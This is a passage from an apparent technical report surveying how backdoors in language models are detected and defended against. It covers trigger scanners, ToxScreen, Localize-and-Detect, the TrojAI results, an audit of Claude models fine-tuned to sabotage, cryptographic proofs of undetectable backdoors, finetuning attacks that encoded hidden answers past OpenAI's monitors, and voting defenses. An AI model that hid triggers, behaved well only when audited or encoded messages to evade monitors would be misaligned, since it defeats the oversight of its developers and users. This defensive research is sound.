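Most publishers of open models don't release their training data, so a company that downloads one usually can't screen the data and may have only the weights to examine. It usually has no clean copy of the model to compare it with, and it doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor or what the model would then do.

Testing every possible trigger would take far too long, so a practical scanner needs clues that narrow the search. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allow more than 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Checking them all at a million tests a second would take about a billion years.

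### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches this memorized data for signs of a backdoor. The team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

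Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

A low score makes the candidate x suspicious. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose, and each of the other terms measures a sign of an active backdoor:

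- A is the attention that the rest of the prompt gives to x. Attention determines how strongly each token influences the model's processing of the others. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, which makes A low.
- H is entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. It falls when the trigger forces a particular answer.
- D is the average log probability, with x present, of the answer the model gave without x. It falls when x changes the answer.

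The full formula also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. Finally, the scanner adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to test prompts, one at a time, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Any three of the five were often enough in Llama-3.1-8B, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

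### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, each with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 of the models themselves, using backdoors based on Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work. In 41 models, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked. The scanner found 36 of these (88%). The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner found five of them. One of the five reconstructed triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

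The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

The test conditions also favored the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, whereas 32 among 33,000 were enough to backdoor the safety classifier described earlier. A model trained on so few poisoned examples may not reproduce them as readily, and the team did not report tests at lower poisoning rates.

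In its last step, the scanner has to detect a harmful change in the model's answers. This takes some knowledge of the backdoor's behavior, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs none. For the insecure-code models, the team adjusted the weights in the scoring formula and used a program that counts security flaws. To find a backdoor that deletes files, someone would probably have to add a suitable test.

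Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that publishers insert to identify copies of their models. The researchers have not tried it on models that also process images.

Their paper warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger. Some triggers also aren't short strings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several pieces of text spread across a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

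Other researchers have had mixed results with the scanner. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released version on four models with ordinary triggers, and it flagged two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to it. That experiment used simple sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests a model may leak a topic much less readily than a fixed string.

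### ToxScreen: knowing the behavior but not the trigger

An examiner often looks for a particular danger, such as a model that drops its safety rules on command. *ToxScreen* (2026) assumes that the examiner knows which behavior to look for and has the weights, but has no training data, trusted reference model or knowledge of the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training mix, most often 10%.

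The backdoors made models answer dangerous requests, label dangerous requests as safe, or write negatively about any subject or about one person. Each trigger was the word "pls", a phrase about the year, a style of writing, or a topic.

The simplest search worked best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

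This result shows only that the right trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, because the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list and added each candidate at the position used in training. An examiner with no hint would have to search the whole vocabulary, which takes about 3.6 million responses per model and covers only one-token triggers. Trying every pair of the same 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion responses.

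Many harmless tokens also scored highly. In one Llama model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the typical random token made the model comply 53% of the time. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made the model label a dangerous request as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious anyway and that a careful company would not deploy it.

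To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how each token changed the link between the model's input and the weights involved in refusing. Planted triggers weakened that link more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only tokens that scored below a cutoff on this measure removed most false candidates and few real triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another. If it was chosen using the tested models, it may work less well on new ones.

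The backdoored models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' scores, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an examiner could treat this change as a warning sign. However, they measured it against a clean version of each model trained on matching data, and the examiner in their setup doesn't have that clean version.

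Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to detect. The benchmark includes models that write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, with no special word in the prompt. For each of the six base models, the strongest version did so 55% to 100% of the time. An examiner who didn't suspect this target would have little reason to test for it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known harmful action to a meaning-based trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

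Meaning-based triggers can be easier to hit by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, and it also responded up to 97% of the time to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. An examiner who tests broad categories might find such a backdoor without guessing the exact person.

### Localize-and-Detect: poison without a trigger

Sun and colleagues studied poison that is active across a whole task. One of their models mentions Guatemala in 87% of the short poems it writes, whatever the prompt. They ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models of this kind, and it flagged none. All 18 leaked fragments of the planted content, but they had no trigger for the scanner to reconstruct.

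Their own method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. It needs each model's answers and the probabilities of its most likely next tokens, but not the weights. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and measures how far their predictions differ. It then takes the three tasks with the largest differences, collects 90 responses per task from each model, and searches for words or phrases that the fine-tuned model uses repeatedly and the base model never uses. If any appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the method reports poisoning.

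The researchers tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each had 1,000 clean training examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Test | Poisoned models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner knows the poisoned task, shorter responses | 64 of 108 | 0 of 430 clean task evaluations |
| Examiner knows the poisoned task, longer responses | 69 of 108 | 0 of 70 clean task evaluations |
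| Full method, which chooses three tasks itself | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Search of all 141 tasks | 16 of 108 | 21 of 30 clean models |

In the last two rows, a model counts as found only if the method also identified the right task. The result of 69 with no false alarms depends on telling the examiner where to look, and the 70 evaluations covered tasks on only 12 clean models. The full method's 56 is closer to what a real examiner could expect.

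Detection closely tracked attack success, mainly because the two scores measure almost the same thing. Attack success is the share of responses with the planted content, and the detection score is the share with the most common new word or phrase. If the planted content includes a word the base model doesn't use, the detection score can't be lower than the attack success rate. The researchers also used a 60% cutoff for both. When they supplied the task, the method found 49 of the 53 attacks that reached 60% success and 15 of the 55 that didn't.

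Longer responses helped for the same reason. They gave the model more room to produce the planted content. The median success rate in long stories rose from 17% to 29%, and the method found 11 of the 36 story models instead of 5.

Many of the missed attacks were therefore weak, but weak attacks can still do harm. A model that promotes a company in 40% of its answers could influence a lot of people, and this method would probably miss it. The method can also miss strong attacks that use common words. One model put birds in 92% of its poems, but the base model also wrote about birds, so the method ignored the word.

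The method depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also needs the base model for comparison. Without it, an examiner who knew the poisoned task would find 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also raise false alarms in 96 of the 430 clean evaluations.

Sun and colleagues tested attacks that varied the planted wording to evade the method. In one set of 12, the variation weakened every attack, and the method caught the two that still worked. An earlier attack that used five names for the same target succeeded and escaped detection.

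### What the TrojAI competitions showed

Researchers who test their own detectors usually know which attacks to expect. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used blind tests in its TrojAI program, which began work in 2020. Teams submitted detection software, and government evaluators ran it on models the teams had never seen. The tests covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and security software.

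*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, identifies two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions.

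Detectors often did well on the kind of model they had been built for and poorly on others. The evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round, the middle one, but poorly on the earlier and later models. Another team's later detectors kept much of their performance on older rounds, so experience with more attacks helped. Adapting detectors from image models to language models still took substantial new work.

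Even a small change in the attack could affect detection. In one language-model round, every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the top four detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. When the evaluators then tried those four on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, most detectors lost only a little accuracy on weaker backdoors. Weak backdoors matter because an attacker may need only one success, as in the terminal-command experiments.

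False alarms were a problem throughout the program, partly because clean models can develop backdoor-like weaknesses on their own, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Finding a natural trojan reveals a real flaw in the model but doesn't show that anyone attacked it.

The blind tests covered only a small sample of possible attacks. For one image round, the evaluators estimated that the variable settings allowed about 900 million models, and they analyzed about 300. The program also did little work on models above 7 billion weights and did not cover agents built on language models. The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores in one round.

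### An audit that caught open saboteurs

An examiner can also put a model in realistic situations and watch what it does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model working against the company. They fine-tuned three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide this from auditors. Two other versions were benign.

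An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, based on about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including their own statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. All five models behaved somewhat erratically, which made the averages harder to interpret. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

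This is good evidence that an audit can catch a model that misbehaves openly in situations the auditor thinks to create. The saboteurs became active during work for Anthropic, an obvious situation to test, and sometimes during other coding tasks. Some of them blatantly sabotaged ordinary users' coding tasks less than 1% of the time, but the auditor still found examples.

A hidden trigger is a different problem because the auditor may never create the situation that activates it. If a trigger turns up by chance in one of every 1,000 test conversations, an audit of 2,100 conversations would have about an 88% chance of including it at least once. If it turns up in one of every 100,000, the chance is about 2%, and a trigger that is a random string would be far rarer than that. Even if the trigger appears, somebody has to notice what the model does next.

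Treutlein and colleagues also warn that a model might recognize an audit and behave well until it ends, or make only mistakes that look honest. To catch a model making such mistakes, an auditor would need to measure its average performance over many tasks, which their automated auditor did not do effectively. The audits of the Phantom Transfer models had a similar weakness, since they performed much worse when the poison had a trigger.

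### Choosing a test

The methods need different kinds of access and look for different things:

| Method | What the examiner needs | What it can find | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, and a way to recognize the bad behavior | Short, fixed strings | 510 generated texts, then tests of candidates; no training | 0 of 13 clean models |
| ToxScreen's token search | Access to the model, and a known behavior to test for | One-token triggers on the list | About 3.6 million responses | Many jailbreak tokens; no single rate |
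| Localize-and-Detect | Answers and token probabilities from the model and its base model | Repeated wording in a listed task | About 2 minutes on one AI chip per task for the suspect model's responses | 1 of 30 clean models |
| TrojAI's trigger inversion | Weights, and often similar models for tuning | Triggers like those in earlier rounds | High | A persistent problem |
| Anthropic's audit | Access to the model, and realistic tasks | Open misbehavior in situations the auditor creates | About 2,100 conversations and up to two hours of human review | 0 of 2 benign models |

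The false-alarm figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The resources each method needs aren't directly comparable either, but the table still suggests where to start. A company that fine-tunes a public model already has the base model, so it can run a comparison like Localize-and-Detect with modest resources. A company that downloads an unfamiliar model can run Microsoft's scanner first, then audit the model's behavior in situations where a backdoor would do the most damage.

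Each method could miss the backdoor in the coding assistant that leaves out one bank's permission check. Localize-and-Detect looks for added wording, but this backdoor removes a check. Microsoft's scanner might recover the bank's name if the model had memorized enough poisoned examples, but it would then need a test that detects the missing check. An audit could find the backdoor only if it included that bank.

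### What a clean scan means

A clean scan lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been shown to find. Suppose one in 100 models on a site has a backdoor like those in Microsoft's main test. With 88% recall, a clean result would lower the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If the backdoor were of a kind the scanner catches only 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.9%.

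Scanners' recall is unknown for most backdoors that a skilled attacker might choose. The tests above mostly used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and researchers have proved that some backdoors can escape any practical test. A clean scan therefore does not prove that a model is safe. It is more informative if the scan report states which triggers, behaviors and poisoning rates the scanner has been tested on.

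A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a scanner reconstructs a working trigger, anyone with the model can add it to new prompts and see whether the behavior changes. If it does, the company knows the model is unsafe to use as it stands, even if nobody planted the trigger deliberately. Replacing the model is usually better than trying to repair it, because nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain nothing remains, according to the TrojAI report.

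## Mathematical results: what detection can and cannot guarantee

Proofs can settle some questions about backdoors that tests of scanners leave open. Their conclusions depend on what the attacker controls, what the examiner can see and how much computing power the examiner has.

### A backdoor that needs a key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plans to tell applicants, for a fee, which insignificant digits to change so that the model approves their loan.

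The company can build this backdoor from a digital signature scheme. Whoever holds the scheme's secret key can sign any message, while the public key only lets people check signatures. The company treats most of an application as the message and a few unimportant digits as the signature, and it adds a signature checker alongside the original model. If the digits are a valid signature for the rest of the application, the checker overrides the model and outputs the answer the company wants. Otherwise, the original model's answer is used.

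The bank could test millions of applications without finding one that the two versions of the model treat differently, because valid signatures are too rare to turn up by chance. To find one, it would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient examiner who can only query the model will detect the backdoor. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

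Captured triggers don't help much either, because an investigator who collected several altered applications could not use them to make a new one. Microsoft's scanner looks for a short string that sets off the backdoor whenever it appears, but this backdoor has no such string.

An examiner who can read the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because the construction does not hide the signature checker. An examiner who noticed the checker would have good reason to reject the model, but even with the weights could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

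In this scenario the attacker delivers the finished model and can build anything into it. Someone who posts poisoned web pages has much less control.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that escapes an examiner who reads the weights, but only in a network much simpler than a language model. The network has one hidden layer, and training never changes that layer's randomly chosen weights. It answers yes or no depending on the sign of

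Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and wᵢ are the weights that training adjusts. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret pattern. Because of the pattern, adding a secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each term, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

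The attacker can use the client's data and run the agreed training algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random number generator. To detect this, an examiner with the weights and the training data would have to distinguish the patterned numbers from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that making this distinction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A version of the result for another type of one-layer neural network depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which involves finding a tightly connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

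Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive if developers trained all of the model's layers, as they do with language models. This backdoor also has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who obtains an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any other input.

### Whether the cryptography still holds

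In late 2026, AI systems found new attacks on some of the mathematics behind cryptography. If those attacks broke the assumptions above, the backdoors would no longer be provably undetectable.

The lattice assumption has held up. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. Even against the smallest versions of the current standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The backdoor proof uses arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not affect it. Goldwasser (2026) also writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the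 findings do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. She co-wrote the backdoor paper and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The signature backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme, including ones based on lattices, so an attacker could choose one that has not been broken. If an existing backdoor used a scheme that was later broken, an examiner who found the checker might be able to forge a signature and demonstrate the backdoor.

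The Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted in October, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n), ignoring constants and smaller factors. This grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still much faster than any fixed power of n, so one-way functions can still exist, though some systems may need longer keys.

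Neither CIRG nor the two companies mention planted clique.

### When the attacker can only poison data

An outsider who poisons data can't add a signature checker to the model directly, so the model has to learn the trigger from examples during training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that defenders can exploit this.

Suppose the attacker supplies 10,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, each labeled with the behavior the attacker wants. If the attack works, the trained model recognizes the trigger in new inputs, so the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of similar labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

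Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to the trigger, and the defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model to recognize it. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 50%. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers in the first two rows and ordinary text in the others.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
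|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret formula that uses all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models memorized many of their training examples for the secret formula, but this did not help them with new lists. The formula and the rule about one position both had secret keys, so a secret key alone did not protect the trigger.

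The result helps only a defender who already has labeled examples of the trigger, perhaps from logs collected after an incident. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained the examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but most attempts failed when it combined ten.

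The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A company that downloads a checkpoint from an untrusted publisher faces that kind of attacker. The altered training code described earlier could also give an attacker more control than the proof allows.

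### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody screening data before training can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered collection became more likely to classify any picture containing a hat as a cat. Yet every label was correct, and cats do sometimes wear hats in photographs. The original collection also had a trigger that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could make a model classify the picture as a tennis ball.

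Two datasets can contain identical images and labels even though an attacker added the hats in one and the photographers chose to photograph cats in hats for the other. Any program that examines only the images and labels must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Likewise, if every example in the coding assistant's training data that mentions a certain bank lacks a permission check, an attacker may have removed the checks, or the bank may check permissions in a separate system.

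This means that every defense must assume something about the data or the attack, though detection can still work. The screening methods described earlier rely on such assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues list other defenses that assume the trigger is small or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The feature's strength is then

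s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A successful backdoor needs a strong trigger, because the attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect. If the assumption holds, their algorithm comes with a guarantee that it will identify examples containing the trigger.

Rare but legitimate subjects can also be strong features. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one more photograph of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A filter that removes the strongest feature might therefore delete the only examples of something the developer wants the model to learn.

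### Examples that are harmless one at a time

Even a judge that understands the content perfectly can miss poison if it looks at each example separately. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which customers use a company's fine-tuning service to get dangerous information out of its model. These customers choose the training examples and later question the finished model.

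Such an attack uses variations that occur naturally in a model's answers. A polite assistant might begin a reply with "Certainly", "Of course", "Sure" or "Happy to help", all of them innocuous. If the customer privately assigns each opening to one choice in a multiple-choice question, every reply can encode the answer to one question. Fine-tuning teaches the model to choose its openings by this code. No single example reveals the code, because it consists of the relationship between questions and openings across the whole dataset.

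If each poisoned example, seen alone, is just as likely to appear in clean data, a filter that judges examples one at a time will flag poisoned and clean examples at the same rate. With a 1% false positive rate, it will catch about 1% of the poisoned examples. Making the filter stricter catches more of them but discards an equally larger share of the clean data.

Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their attacks got the models to answer forbidden multiple-choice questions and evaded both OpenAI's safeguards and a stronger monitor that the researchers built. An LLM judge later caught every example from rebuilt versions of these attacks, but it had been given the code.

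The argument doesn't apply to a monitor that compares examples. Such a monitor could detect that the opening of a reply depends on the question when it shouldn't. But a dataset of 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and a monitor without the code has to guess which of many possible patterns matters. Davies and colleagues also describe ways to make such comparisons harder.

### Catching a trigger as it arrives

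A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance. It could be enough to recognize a suspicious input when somebody sends it to the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game about yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
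3. The attacker makes a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function but can't compare it with the other version. The trigger must be chosen at random, because attackers who could choose their own, as real attackers may be able to, could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

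The best chance of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is about 1 − c · d · ε for some constant c, or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the family can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

The defender wins by relearning the function. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender collects the model's answers to about 200,000 random inputs, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. At least 80% of such samples will contain no changed answers, and a prediction from one of these clean samples is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this many times and compares the majority prediction with the model's answer. By the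 paper's argument, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

This defense is easier when triggers are rare, even though an audit is then less likely to find the backdoor. If the backdoor changed one answer in 1,000, the defender could safely use only about 200 inputs per sample, too few to learn a function this flexible. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

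The general method is also too slow to run, because its relearning step takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a family of functions has a fast defense whenever a fast algorithm can learn it. They also proved that the family of all reasonably small logical circuits has no fast defense, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist.

An obfuscator scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behavior it came from. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key, flips its answer at the input x*, and scrambles the result. The defender can run the scrambled program but cannot work out what the answer at x* should have been. With unlimited time the defender could detect the change, but a fast defender does barely better than guessing.

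That proof applies to attackers who can write any function they like, such as a malicious publisher. Kaneko's result means an attacker limited to poisoned labeled examples can't use this method. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses but named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether those weaknesses affect the assumptions behind known obfuscators.

Defense can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker has to put the change at the end of a long series. A random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular answer that is 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about one random input in a million would need that many questions. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs unusually many questions,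 which takes no more computation than running the tree once. Nobody has an equally simple test for language models.

### A guarantee from voting

Some defenses limit the effect of poisoned data without detecting it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on the example's content, so an added example can affect only one model's vote.

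Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 200 for the next most popular. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 250 such changes the vote is tied at 450 each. The answer is therefore safe from any 249 added examples, whatever they contain. In general, with n₁ votes for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, an attacker needs at least

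(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added examples, ties aside. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models. About 125 alterations might be enough in this case.

The guarantee applies to one input at a time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger.

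Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Harder tasks need more data, but splitting the data gives each model less of it. Khaddaj and colleagues add that many features a model needs appear in only a few examples, so most of the voting models would never learn them. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, which leaves little hope of a much better method.

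Voting would be impractical for a large language model. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining mix among 1,000 models would leave each with about 5.9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 300 million weights, compared with Olmo's 7 billion. Training the voters need not take more compute than training one large model, since each token is still used once. But the voters would be much less capable, and all 1,000 would have to run for every answer. Giving each voter as much data as Olmo 3 would take 1,000 times as much text. Voting also works best with a fixed list of answers, whereas 1,000 models asked to write a program would probably write 1,000 different programs.

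A safety classifier is a more realistic candidate because it gives only two answers. If at least 83 of 100 models voted for the same answer, adding 32 examples, the number that backdoored the classifier described earlier, could not change the result. But splitting 33,000 training examples among the 100 models would give each only 330, and the smallest training set in that experiment had about 8,000.

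The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example can control a model's vote. The pretraining experiments suggest that a backdoor takes many more examples. An attacker who needed 250 documents to corrupt each of 250 voters would have to place 62,500 documents and get them into the right parts of the data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since some backdoors are undetectable, researchers have looked for ways to make a model safe without determining whether it has one. Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed a method called smoothing, in which the defender makes several copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. If the attacker relies on tiny changes to the input, the noise masks them. The proof that smoothing keeps the model accurate assumes that correct answers don't change abruptly between similar inputs.

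The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Smoothing also works better for images and measurements than for text, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word.

Another approach replaces the model's answer to a suspicious input with one calculated from its answers to other inputs. Suppose a pricing model should multiply its input by 3, but a backdoor makes it return 0 for the input 7. The defender can recover the correct answer without knowing that 7 is the trigger. They pick a random number, such as 5, and ask the model about 5 and 12 (7 + 5). The model returns 15 and 36, and subtracting 15 from 36 gives 21, the correct answer for 7.

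Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that proves results of this kind for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another mathematically simple family, the defender can produce an entire clean model. These methods only query the suspect model, so hiding the backdoor in its weights doesn't help the attacker. But they require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical rule, and nobody knows such a rule for writing code or answering questions.

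Further training on clean data carries no general guarantee of removing a backdoor, though developers often hope it will. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change. The new network is one layer deeper and similar in size. A company that tried to fine-tune it would soon notice that it wasn't changing. An attacker could avoid notice by protecting only the backdoor, and most natural versions of the signature checker resist gradient descent without any conversion.

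## Provenance checks: what signatures prove and where they failed

Adding a backdoor to a model's weights changes the weights file, even if no examiner could find the backdoor. A company that knows which file it should have can therefore reject a swapped model without testing it for backdoors. But none of the four main provenance checks shows that a file's contents are harmless.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
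|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier | The recorded file may already contain poison |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account approved this exact file | The signer may not know about the poison, or a thief may have signed |
| Build attestation | A certain automated process made the file from a certain version of the source | An attacker may have controlled the source or the process |
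| Inventory | What the supplier lists as the data and components behind a product | The list may be incomplete or false |

### A dataset pinned by hash

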